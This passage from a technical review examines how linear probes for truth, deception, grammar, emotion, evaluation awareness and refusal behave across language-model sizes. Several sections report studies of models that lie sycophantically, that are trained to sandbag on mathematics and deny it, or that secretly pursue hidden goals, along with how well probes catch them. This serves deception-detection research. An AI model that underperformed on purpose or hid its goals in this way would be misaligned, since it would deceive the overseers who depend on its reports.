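Small models also know fewer facts. Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completed only 32% of 200 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset with many obscure facts. A full linear probe had an AUROC of 0.989 on 45 pairs of well-known facts but 0.854 on CounterFact. Comparisons between model sizes should therefore use facts that all the models know.

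The general direction also exists in a larger Qwen model. *Social Priors* (2026) reports one for Qwen3-32B, fitted on statements about cities, translations and their negations, with an AUROC of 1.0 within both the affirmative and the negated statements. Without refitting, it reached an AUROC of 0.94–1.00 on 200 other statements in 15 models, and fine-tuning didn't weaken it. However, at a threshold that mislabelled 1% of false statements as true, it typically labelled only half of the true ones correctly. Because the fit included negated statements, the result doesn't show whether affirmative statements alone would be enough to find the direction.

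Training can change the sign of transfer without changing the model's size. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes on simple statements about cities and tested them on the negated versions, before and after the models learned to imitate example dialogues. The paper reports the results as d′, a measure of separation, and the table shows them converted to AUROC.

| Model | Base model | After training on dialogues |
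|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.16 | 0.98 |

Probes trained directly on negated statements separated true from false ones perfectly in both base models. The truth of negated statements was therefore decodable before the additional training, but its direction agreed with that of affirmative statements only afterward. The models' own answers also improved. The base version of Apertus tended to rate true negated statements as less likely to be true than false ones, while the trained version rated every true one above every false one.

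To find where the improvement arises, Laubrock transplanted activations from the trained models into the base models. In OLMo 2, replacing only the statement's activations at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement in the answers. In Apertus, this kind of replacement produced at most 23% at any layer tested, and most of the improvement came from the positions after the statement. Further training can therefore change how a model represents a statement, or work mainly by changing how later positions use it. Unlike Marks and Tegmark's prompts, these asked about truth before presenting the statement, which may affect how well the directions agree.

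Bao and colleagues found less difference between base and chat models. In three of their four pairs, probes transferred on the same number of topics in both versions. In the fourth, Llama-3.1-70B, they transferred on one more topic in the chat version. Someone comparing a small base model with a large chat model could still mistake an effect of chat training for an effect of size.

Other recent results suggest that larger models separate truth from falsehood more clearly, but give less support to the idea that they represent truth more abstractly. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) measured how clearly activations distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The signal-to-noise ratio rose from 8.1 to 11.2 between the 1B and 8B Llama models, and from 8.4 to 14.9 between the 1.5B and 7B Qwen models. But the directions depended on the task. A direction from ARC, a set of science questions,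 improved accuracy by only 5–13 percentage points when used to choose answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The strong results on TruthfulQA required a direction calibrated on that test.

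## Where truth directions stop generalizing in large models

Most of the truth probes described so far were tested on simple facts. Ying and colleagues examined how far truth directions generalize to other kinds of truth and to prompts that encourage false answers. Their main results come from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so they show where generalization fails in a fairly large model.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

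The statements cover five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical, where the model's reply is a judgment of whether an action is wrong. Some false versions add "not", while others change a number or swap in wrong information, so no single wording marks a statement as false.

Two more datasets cover sycophantic lying and lying on request. For sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues recorded a model's answers to multiple-choice science questions, then asked again with an introduction from a supposed expert who favored one option. If the model switched from its original answer to the expert's, they counted the new answer as a lie. The matching honest example has the same question and expert, but the expert favors the model's original answer. For lying on request, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest.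 A false statement then counts as honest because the user asked for it, and a true one counts as a lie.

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out examples from its own dataset. Probes transferred well among the five kinds of truth but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lie.

For lying on request, the labels are reversed, so a probe for literal truth should score close to 0. It scored 0.55 instead, which means that whether a statement was true hardly affected the probe's output once the prompt asked for dishonesty. A probe trained on these lies scored 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, or 0.72 with its sign flipped, so the two settings share some information about literal truth.

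Sycophancy is harder to interpret because a switched answer is a lie only if the model still represents its first answer as correct. A physics professor's opinion is evidence about a physics question, so the model may have changed its assessment. A truth probe would then correctly score the new answer as true, and its AUROC would be near 0.5. To reduce this risk, Ying and colleagues kept only cases where the model had been confident in its first answer or, in another version, had answered correctly. The results hardly changed. Still, the model switched less often when it was more confident, as one would expect if the expert's opinion sometimes changed its assessment.

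The probe trained on sycophancy can't succeed by detecting agreement alone, because the model agrees with the expert in both halves of each pair. This control is stricter than the one in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), where honest agreement makes up 29% of the nonsycophantic examples. A probe that only detected agreement would misclassify those examples but would still classify about 85% of a balanced test set correctly.

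### What a probe trained on everything shows

A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them, so Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist even where transfer between two domains fails. This is correct if "general" means only that one direction separates the classes in every domain, but such a direction can exist without a shared concept.

Let uᵢ be the difference between the average honest and dishonest activations in domain i. If activations vary little around these averages, a probe w works in every domain when w·uᵢ is positive for every i. If there are seven domains and their difference vectors are linearly independent, we can find a w that gives these products any seven values we choose. A joint probe would therefore also exist if the labels were swapped in the fictional domain alone, or in any other combination of domains, for all 128 possible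 labelings. A useful control would be to train joint probes on these arbitrary labelings and see whether they do worse than the probe trained on the real labels.

Leaving a whole domain out of the training data would test abstraction better. Ying and colleagues recommend training probes on data as diverse as possible, but warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss new kinds of deception.

### Erasing general and specific directions

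Concept erasure changes activations so that linear probes can no longer detect a concept. Ying and colleagues used it to look for truth directions that work in all domains, in some domains, or in only one.

Their first method trains a probe on all domains, scales its weights w to length 1 and replaces every activation h with

h − (h·w)w,

which removes everything along w. They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process. This gave five directions at right angles to each other, all accurate across domains. The accuracy of the first ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a scenario about insider trading.

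Next, they removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains and trained probes on each domain separately. Most of these probes were accurate in their own domain and near chance elsewhere, so the model has directions that separate true from false in only one domain. These directions could reflect subtle cues in the statements rather than a special kind of truth. Another language model generated most of the statements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it may have introduced such cues. A cue found only in the fictional statements, for example, would also produce a direction that works only there.

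The second method, LEACE, makes the average activations of true and false statements equal while changing the activations as little as possible. After Ying and colleagues used it to erase one kind of truth, probes for that kind did no better than chance. Newly trained probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly in their own domains, but transferred to some domains and not others. This suggests that groups of domains share directions.

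Two domains can have much in common even if a new probe is perfectly accurate in one after the other's truth direction is erased. Suppose their truth directions have a cosine of 0.9. Removing the first leaves √(1 − 0.9²), or 44%, of the second's length. If the class averages in the second domain were 12 standard deviations apart, they are now about 5.2 apart, and a new probe still makes only 0.4% errors. Failures of transfer are therefore more informative than accuracy within each domain.

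Ying and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect answers, using Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions. They compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering with domain-specific directions raised the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5% on average, while steering with the general direction lowered it by about 7%.

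The effects are small, and the comparison gives the specific directions an advantage because most of them came from factual data, like the test questions, whereas the general direction also had to fit sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even worse than the general one. The result is a reason not to assume that a good monitoring direction will steer well, and *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that being able to detect deception doesn't always mean being able to control it. The result doesn't establish that general directions have no role in how models produce true answers.

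### Chat training and size

The study's clearest evidence about scale comes from comparing base and chat models. The table shows how well probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth detected sycophantic lies.

| Llama model | Base, AUROC | Chat, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.62 |

The larger model has almost nine times as many parameters as the smaller one, but transfer was the same in both base models and only 0.03 higher in the larger chat model. Chat training had a larger effect, lowering transfer by 0.12–0.15.

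Comparing two model sizes can't rule out a modest trend with size. The sycophancy examples also depend on which answers each model switches, so the two models may have been tested on different questions. The effect of chat training has more support, since it also appeared in a 3B Llama model, but in two Qwen models it appeared only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights.

In the models that Laubrock studied, training on dialogues brought the truth directions of affirmative and negated statements closer together, so chat training doesn't always make representations of truth less abstract. Ying and colleagues suggest that chat models may be more sycophantic than base models partly because they represent sycophancy separately from other falsehoods. Their data fit this idea, but chat training could also have caused the two changes independently.

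### Harder tasks and different instructions

Poulis and colleagues made statements harder to check, rather than changing their social setting as sycophancy does. In their simplest task, each statement places one city in a country. Later tasks require counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A separate series uses equations with one, two or three arithmetic operations.

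In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for single facts were almost perfect from layer 4, while probes for arithmetic and for counting in longer lists reached their best scores in much later layers. Researchers who use simple facts to choose a layer may therefore miss truth directions for harder statements.

Transfer also failed at layer 25, well past the early layers where negation reversed the probes. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Readability began to drop at three cities. With two cities, the model can check each one separately, as it would for two facts joined by "and", but a third generally requires counting.

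A probe trained on one-operation equations was similarly limited. It transferred very well to facts about cities (0.96) but much less well to equations with two or three operations. So transfer depended more on how many steps it took to check a statement than on its topic.

These failures don't all have the same cause. For five cities, the score of 0.82 shows that the activations contain a good deal of information about truth that the simpler probe misses. For three operations, even probes trained on that task did poorly under one of the prompts (0.59), so the model may not have computed whether the equation was correct. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' answers, which would help tell these cases apart. Statements with more cities or operations are also longer, which could contribute to the failures.

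Truth directions also depended on the instructions in the prompt. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the probe directions with and without the instruction were nearly perpendicular in some layers. Low cosine similarity alone can be misleading, but probes trained on one kind of prompt also did much worse on the other in some cases.

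Instructing the model to give an assessment also improved transfer between tasks. Probes trained on two-operation equations transferred only weakly to city facts without this instruction, but reached 0.96 with it. Random words or a neutral instruction to read the sentence also changed the directions but didn't produce this improvement. Asking for an assessment may therefore lead the model to represent the results of different tasks more similarly.

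The difficulty limit appeared in all four models, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters. Size made little difference within this range, but the limit might still depend on capability. A model that can count longer lists without writing out its steps might have a truth direction that covers those lists. Testing this requires studying larger models and checking which tasks each one can solve.

### Counting deception directions

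Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found a much stronger relation with model size. They had six models write short persuasive arguments for the correct or the incorrect answer to a question, then trained linear probes to tell the two apart. Accuracy was near chance in a 1.5B Qwen model and 70–80% in the 7B and 14B ones. It exceeded 90% in a 7B model that DeepSeek had trained further for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy in the 1.5B reasoning model was below 70%, so the evidence that reasoning training helps comes mainly from one model.

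Larger models' greater knowledge could explain much of the increase. The questions came from subjects such as law, ethics and marketing, and a small model often lacks the knowledge to identify the correct option. Its argument for the wrong option then isn't deceptive, so a probe has no deception to detect. Each model also wrote its own arguments, so the probes for different model sizes used different data. Larger models followed the instructions better, which would make their examples cleaner.

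Boxo and colleagues then removed the probe's direction, trained another probe and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. That took about 20 rounds in the 3B model and nearly 100 in the 14B and the 7B reasoning model. They describe the results as many separate directions that encode deception, but there are at least three other possible explanations. The model may store the same information redundantly, it may represent several concepts that each correlate with deception, or the extra rounds may come from spare dimensions and the way the method works.

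The method can produce a high count even if the two classes differ along only one direction. Suppose each probe has a cosine of c with the remaining difference between the class averages. After n rounds, the share of the original difference that is left is

(1 − c²)^(n/2).

| Cosine between probe and difference in means | Rounds until a tenth of the difference is left |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11 |
| 0.4 | 27 |
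| 0.2 | 113 |

Low cosines between probe directions are common, as the comparisons between logistic regression and difference-in-means showed. They can be even lower in wide models, where a probe trained on limited data fits more noise. Each round then removes less of the real difference, so greater width could increase the number of rounds needed to bring accuracy down to chance, even without any additional deception concepts. Higher initial accuracy could also increase this number, because accuracy has further to fall.

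The number of directions depends heavily on the method. For a label with two values, LEACE removes only one direction, yet that was enough to reduce Ying and colleagues' probes to chance performance. "Nearly 100 directions" is best understood as the number of rounds the iterative procedure took.

The 7B reasoning model is narrower than the 14B model but took about as many rounds, so width isn't the whole explanation. One could test for redundancy by checking whether probes from different rounds make the same errors on held-out examples. If the directions represent different concepts, they should instead work on different kinds of deception.

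Other evidence also suggests that deception covers several concepts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that choosing the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper bound because it depends on choosing the best probe for each type after seeing the results. In tests on synthetic data, however, matched probes often beat the baseline even when chosen in advance.

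### Deception probes up to a trillion parameters

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) has the widest comparison of model sizes, testing 31 open models with 2 billion to about a trillion parameters on trivia questions. A false answer could count as a lie only if the model had answered the same question correctly under a neutral prompt, which removes much of the knowledge problem in the study by Boxo and colleagues. The prompts gave 64 reasons to lie and 64 to be honest.

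One probe was trained on true and false statements under honest or deceptive instructions. The other used the model's activations while the model answered the follow-up question "Did you lie in the last message?" The table shows balanced accuracy for some of the models, which is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers. The capability index combines scores on several benchmarks.

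| Model | Capability index | Fact-trained probe | Follow-up probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 15 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Across all the models with an index score, accuracy rose with capability for both probes and for two detectors that don't use activations (rank correlations of 0.41–0.71). Capability again seems to matter more than parameter count, since both probes did better on Qwen3.5-4B than on Qwen3-32B, which is eight times as large. But there are clear exceptions to the capability trend. The follow-up probe did worse on the largest Gemma 4 model than on the smallest, and neither probe did especially well on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model tested.

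The fact-trained probe had to generalize from simple statements to lies about trivia, so its improvement is some evidence of growing abstraction. It could also reflect greater separation between the classes. Because balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, which was set using ordinary conversations, some of the differences between models may come from the threshold rather than the directions.

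Lies that models were trained to tell were much harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues trained two 27B Qwen models to hide certain behaviors, such as underperforming on mathematics questions, and to deny them when asked. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the fact-trained probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the follow-up probe. The AUROC was 0.75 for both, so part of the failure came from the thresholds. The fact-trained probe also did poorly when the model was prompted, rather than trained, to hide what it knew about the user's gender, so its failure seems to come from the kind of lie. The follow-up probe did well in the prompted version, so its drop probably came from the training.

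More varied data and more flexible probes can recover much of this signal. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 conversations from 28 sources, in which the lies contradicted something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. They tested the probes on lies that the text alone doesn't reveal. The probes reached an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, including several from Cooney and colleagues. The earlier failures therefore don't show that these models lacked a usable signal.

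Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared nine models on tasks in which an agent secretly pursues a second goal. Every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family, and almost all improved with size in the Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 families. The choice of follow-up question mattered less in larger models. It changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 in the 2B Qwen model but by at most 0.06 in those with 9 billion parameters or more, though scores near the maximum have less room to vary.

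These results don't show that a single linear direction becomes sufficient in large models. On Kimi K3, an ensemble of linear probes that each read one token reached 0.89, while two more flexible probes that read many tokens and layers reached 0.98. It is also unclear how much the probes add over asking the model. On the hidden-goal tests, asking a model whether it had been truthful and using the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" worked about as well as the most flexible probe, a small transformer (median AUROC 0.913 against 0.908). Larger models may be easier to probe partly because they are better at assessing their own answers when asked.

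## Sentiment, grammar, refusal and self-knowledge across model sizes

The evidence that concept directions transfer better in larger models is clearer for grammar than for truth. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) looked for a direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. For other concepts, such as emotions and a model's own knowledge, the effect of size is weaker or depends on the layer.

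### Grammar

Li and Kim built difference-in-means probes from last-layer activations at each sentence's final punctuation mark. Their training sentences came from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook and contained many kinds of error. They tested the probes on a different benchmark, BLiMP, so every score measures transfer. BLiMP has 67 sets of sentence pairs, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump", and each set covers one construction.

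A probe succeeded on a set if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of probes trained on shuffled labels and exceeded it by at least five percentage points. The success rate ranged from 13.4% of the sets in Pythia-14m to 94.0% in Qwen3-14B, and parameter count predicted it best. An accuracy of about 55% is enough for success, so these figures show how widely the probes transfer, not how accurate they are. Even in the five models with the strongest signals, successful probes averaged about 67% accuracy on English sentences.

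In a second experiment, Li and Kim trained probes on one construction at a time and tested them on each of 40 constructions. The success rate rose from 7.8% in Pythia-14m to 94.4% in Llama-3.1-8B, and parameter count explained 59% of the variation between models. Many of the constructions belong to the same grammatical phenomenon, such as subject-verb agreement, but leaving out tests within a phenomenon lowered the success rate by only 2.2 percentage points on average, so the probes also transferred between different kinds of grammatical error.

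Accuracy was still 6.6 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, and this gap was largest in small and mid-sized models. Under the transfer-error formula, a probe that is 65% accurate within a phenomenon and 60% accurate across phenomena would have a parallelism of about 0.66. If the classes move twice as far apart and parallelism stays the same, the accuracies rise to 78% and 69%, so the gap widens. A gap that narrows as accuracy rises therefore suggests that the directions have become more parallel, as long as accuracy remains far from 100%. This evidence is indirect because Li and Kim didn't report parallelism for each model.

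They also tested whether the probes merely detect probable text. When they trained the probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Grammar probes transferred to other properties, such as truth and plausibility, in 11% of tests, compared with 56% of tests between grammatical constructions.

Larger models' better handling of grammar also does not fully explain why the probes improve. Li and Kim compared two ways of picking the grammatical sentence in a pair: by the probe's score and by the probability the model assigns to each sentence. The probe did worse by up to 13.4 points, but the gap shrank with model size, and the probe eventually did better by up to 6.9 points. The probes therefore improved more with size than the models' probabilities did.

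In an older experiment, *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, An, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured abstraction through fine-tuning instead of probes. They trained T5 and GPT-2 to translate between two artificial languages, then fine-tuned them on a second translation task with the same grammar but different words. They tested the models on sentence structures that the fine-tuning examples didn't cover. Training on the first task raised accuracy on the second from 18.7% to 71.9% in T5 and from 8.0% to 47.9% in GPT-2. A version of the first task with the same words but a different grammar didn't help, so the models must have reused the grammar.

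The benefit was greater in larger versions of both models and almost absent in models that started from random weights. Larger pretrained models were therefore better at learning a rule they could reuse. But fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the experiment doesn't show that the rule had a shared direction before fine-tuning.

### What a model knows and how hard a problem is

A model may also represent whether it can complete a statement correctly. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, used prompts such as "The director of the movie Inception is". They labelled a fact "known" if more tokens of the correct answer were among the model's top 500 predictions than near the bottom of its ranking, and "forgotten" if the reverse. The model might therefore output a wrong answer even for a "known" fact. Linear probes then predicted the label from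 the activation at the end of the prompt.

The table shows the results for the Pythia models. The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the more common label, and the gains are percentage points above it.

| Parameters | AUROC, test | Accuracy, test | Baseline, test | Gain, test | Gain, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.55 | 82.2% | 82.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.84 | 83.1% | 80.3% | 2.8 | 3.0 |
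| 6.9 billion | 0.86 | 82.7% | 74.6% | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 79.4% | 67.4% | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Tamoyan and colleagues conclude that larger models have greater gains, especially on test data. The test gain is noticeably larger than the training gain only in the 12B model, though, and that difference of 0.9 points is smaller than the standard deviations of about 2 points. Because memorizing labels improves accuracy only on the training data, the nearly equal gains at every size make it unlikely that larger models gain more just because their extra dimensions make labels easier to memorize. A wider model's extra features could still play a part.

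The growth in the gains is also weak evidence about representations, because it comes from the falling baseline. Larger models recall more of the facts, so the two labels become more balanced and guessing "forgotten" is correct less often. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on this balance, rises sharply between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters and then levels off. In Gemma 2, it was 0.90 at both 2 and 9 billion parameters. The signal seems to require a minimum model size but not to strengthen much beyond it.

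The probes were trained and tested on the same four kinds of entity: football players, films, cities and songs. The scores therefore measure how well the information can be decoded, not how abstractly it is represented. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy fell from 82% to 65% when a few other facts about the same entity preceded the prompt. Repeating this test in larger models would show whether the direction depends less on context as models grow.

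In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models to predict the difficulty of 500 problems from each of several benchmarks. The difficulty ratings reflected human performance for competition mathematics and programming, and other language models' performance for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The best rank correlations between predicted and actual difficulty were 0.88 for competition mathematics, 0.81 for programming and 0.58 for GSM8K.

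Lugoloobi and Russell described the effect of size with a power law,

1 − ρ = C · N^(−α),

where ρ is the correlation, N is the number of parameters and C is a constant. For competition mathematics, α was 0.045, so ten times as many parameters would reduce the distance from a perfect correlation by about 10%. The reduction would be 14% for programming and 5% for GSM8K. The fit was also loose, with size explaining 40% of the variation for competition mathematics and 12% for GSM8K (on a logarithmic scale).

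Part of even this small trend could come from how the probes were selected. Lugoloobi and Russell used each model's best combination of layer and token position, and larger models usually have more layers to choose from. The scores for competition mathematics rose only from 0.82 to 0.89 across the range of sizes, and with 500 problems, a correlation of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.01. They also trained and tested each probe on the same benchmark. Training the probes on mathematics and applying them to programming would test abstraction.

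### Sentiment and emotion

Sentiment is closely related to what psychologists call valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, studied valence in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, using about 205,000 short stories that each depict one of 171 emotions. To get each emotion's vector, Hollowell averaged the activations for its stories, subtracted the average for all stories, and removed directions along which activations also vary strongly in neutral text.

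The direction along which the 171 vectors vary most corresponds to valence at every size. In the base models, its correlation with human ratings was 0.71 at 2 billion parameters and 0.72 at 27 billion. A simple classifier that matched new stories to the nearest emotion also did about equally well at every size. Neither measure supports the idea that larger models represent sentiment more linearly. However, Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one, which may have made them unusually similar to it.

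However, the share of the variation along the valence direction fell from 31.6% in the smaller base model to 26.7% in the larger one, because the larger model spread the differences between emotions over more directions. Those directions might encode finer distinctions, but Hollowell didn't identify what they represent. This kind of change would fit *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which reported in 2023 that features change with scale in different ways.

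*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that emotions were easier to decode in larger Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. But its probes had two layers, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the larger models represent emotions more linearly.

### How the choice of layer changes the comparison

Hollowell also measured arousal, or how calm or excited an emotion is. In the base models, the second-strongest direction's correlation with human ratings of arousal rose from 0.50 at 2B to 0.67 at 27B, but the increase depended largely on the choice of layer in the 2B model. Hollowell used the layer two-thirds of the way through each model, which he rounded to layer 17 of 26 in the 2B model. At layer 18, the correlation was 0.66 and the increase almost disappeared. In the chat models, switching from layer 17 to 18 in the 2B model reduced the increase from 0.22 to 0.12.

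Layer choice can matter even more for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) measured it with linear probes in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that it grows with model size according to a power law. They left Qwen models out of the main analysis because they didn't follow the pattern and the benchmark might have been in their training data.

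In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) applied a similar method to 11 models from three families, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek found no sign that the models had memorized the benchmark. The table shows each model's highest AUROC at any layer and how far through the model that layer was.

| Model | Highest AUROC | Depth |
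|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.71 | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.79 | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.79 | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.69 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.75 | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.73 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.66 | 98% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.59 | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.87 | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 43% |

The AUROC didn't rise steadily with size in any family, and in Gemma 2 it fell. The best layer was near the end of most of the smaller Qwen and Gemma models but much earlier in the largest ones. A comparison at 95% depth would therefore test the 3B Qwen model near its best layer and the 32B model far from its own, while a comparison at 3% depth would do the opposite.

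Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly and so make it available earlier. The location of the peak in the 14B model points to a simpler explanation, which is that the probe separates prompts by the tokens they contain. The peak is at a depth of 2%, which is the first of the model's 48 layers. Manek recorded the input to each layer, and the first layer's input consists of the vectors for individual tokens, before the model has combined any of them. Because the probe's score is averaged over the prompt, the score at this layer can depend only on which tokens the prompt contains and how often each appears. In the 32B model, the best score came after one layer of processing.

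A probe for evaluation awareness may separate tests from ordinary requests simply because the two often use different words and layouts. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* tested this by varying the format and the purpose of prompts separately. Its probes mostly responded to the structured format typical of benchmarks and failed to generalize across free-form prompts. This weakens the evidence for and against the claim that evaluation awareness grows with model size, since the probe scores may not measure awareness.

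The shift toward earlier layers may not apply to other concepts. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, looked for the layer where 21 emotions were most distinct in 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. That layer was 25–58% of the way through the model and tended only weakly to be earlier in larger models (correlation −0.48, p = 0.11).

No single rule for choosing a layer makes comparisons between model sizes fair. Using the same relative depth assumes that models of different sizes reach the same stage of processing there. Using each model's best layer avoids this assumption but favors models with more layers, and may compare a layer that represents single words in one model with a layer that represents whole sentences in another. Li and Kim used the last layer of every model, so some of their size effect could arise because small models represent grammaticality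 better in earlier layers. Reporting every layer is safer, as is choosing a layer with one dataset and measuring transfer with another. If larger models do better across a broad range of layers, the choice of layer can't explain the difference.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and in open models one or a few directions account for much of this behavior. A probe that separates refused requests from answered ones could therefore detect the decision to refuse instead of the harmfulness of the request. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found different directions for harmfulness and refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the models' judgment of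 harm.

*HARC* (2026) reports the same separation in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions differ most in late layers, so a comparison of model sizes could again depend on the layer. Refusal may also be more than one concept, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds related but distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models appear to represent refusal in more dimensions. It suggests this may be because they are wider: its 14B model has a width of 5,120, and its 1.5B model has a width of 1,536. As with the counts of deception directions, the extra dimensions could reflect finer distinctions or just more room for redundant dimensions, and neither would make the concept more abstract. Researchers could test abstraction directly by taking a harmfulness direction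 from one kind of request, such as requests for help with fraud, and measuring how well it detects other kinds of harmful requests in models of several sizes.

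## Concepts shared across languages

A sentence and its translation mean nearly the same thing but can differ in every word, in word order and in script. If a probe trained on English also works on Chinese, it can't be relying on particular English words or phrasings. Some surface cues survive translation, including numbers, names and loanwords. Related languages share many more, so testing across English and Chinese is stricter than testing across Spanish and Portuguese.

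Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, found a simple arrangement in XLM-R, a model trained on 100 languages to fill in missing words. Once they subtracted each language's average activation, 88 languages occupied similar subspaces. Shifting activations from one language's average to another's was enough to make the model predict words in the second language. To describe such an arrangement, we can split the activation for concept C in language ℓ into three parts:

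h(C, ℓ) = z(C) + z(ℓ) + m(C, ℓ).

Here z(C) depends only on the concept, z(ℓ) only on the language, and m(C, ℓ) on their combination. As with truth and topic earlier, parallelism is 1 if m is zero. The translation directions that Yang and colleagues measured in Gemma 4 also test this arrangement, but by comparing z(ℓ) across words.

### Averaging a concept over languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether models use representations of concepts that are shared across languages. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B and gave it prompts with five example translations followed by a word to translate. To get an activation for "book" that wasn't specific to one language, they ran prompts that translated the word between five pairs of languages, then averaged the activations at the word's last token.

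They then ran a prompt for translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. From a chosen layer onward, they replaced the activations at the French word with the average activations for "book". The model favored the Chinese word for "book" as long as the replacement started no later than layer 15 of 32. It gave that word a higher probability than when the replacement activations came from a single pair of languages.

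Dumas and colleagues argue that if concepts were bound up with languages, averaging across languages would produce an incoherent mixture, so the model must represent concepts and languages independently. But averaging can also help when concepts are only partly shared. Suppose the difference between two concepts has a shared part, z, and an equally long part, m, that is unrelated from one language to the next. The concept direction in one language then has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction in another. The average direction over five languages has a cosine of 0.65 with the direction in a sixth, because the m parts partly cancel.

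If m were zero, both cosines would be 1 and averaging over languages would not help. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages did not raise the probability. The improvement from averaging over languages is therefore evidence for both a shared part and language-specific parts that averaging reduces.

One of the five words in the average was in Chinese, the output language, which may have made the task easier. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) avoided this by leaving English and both prompt languages out of the average. They tested EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, at 26 stages of its training. For most language pairs, translations produced with the averaged activations were about as accurate as ordinary translations or better, even early in training.

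Körner and colleagues also read the translations and found that some of the gains came from translating words the unmodified model had copied, or from choosing a different sense of an ambiguous word, rather than from better translation ability. For example, the unmodified model copied the French word "coin", which means "corner", into English. This fits the idea that averaging removes language-specific parts, since the Spanish and Polish words for "corner" don't resemble the English word "coin".

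Dumas and colleagues found the same results in six other models, from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 2 70B. Shared concepts therefore don't require a large model, but the experiment doesn't show whether larger models share more across languages.

### Shared grammatical features

Another way to look for shared concepts is to break activations down into smaller pieces. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation h from a large dictionary of directions:

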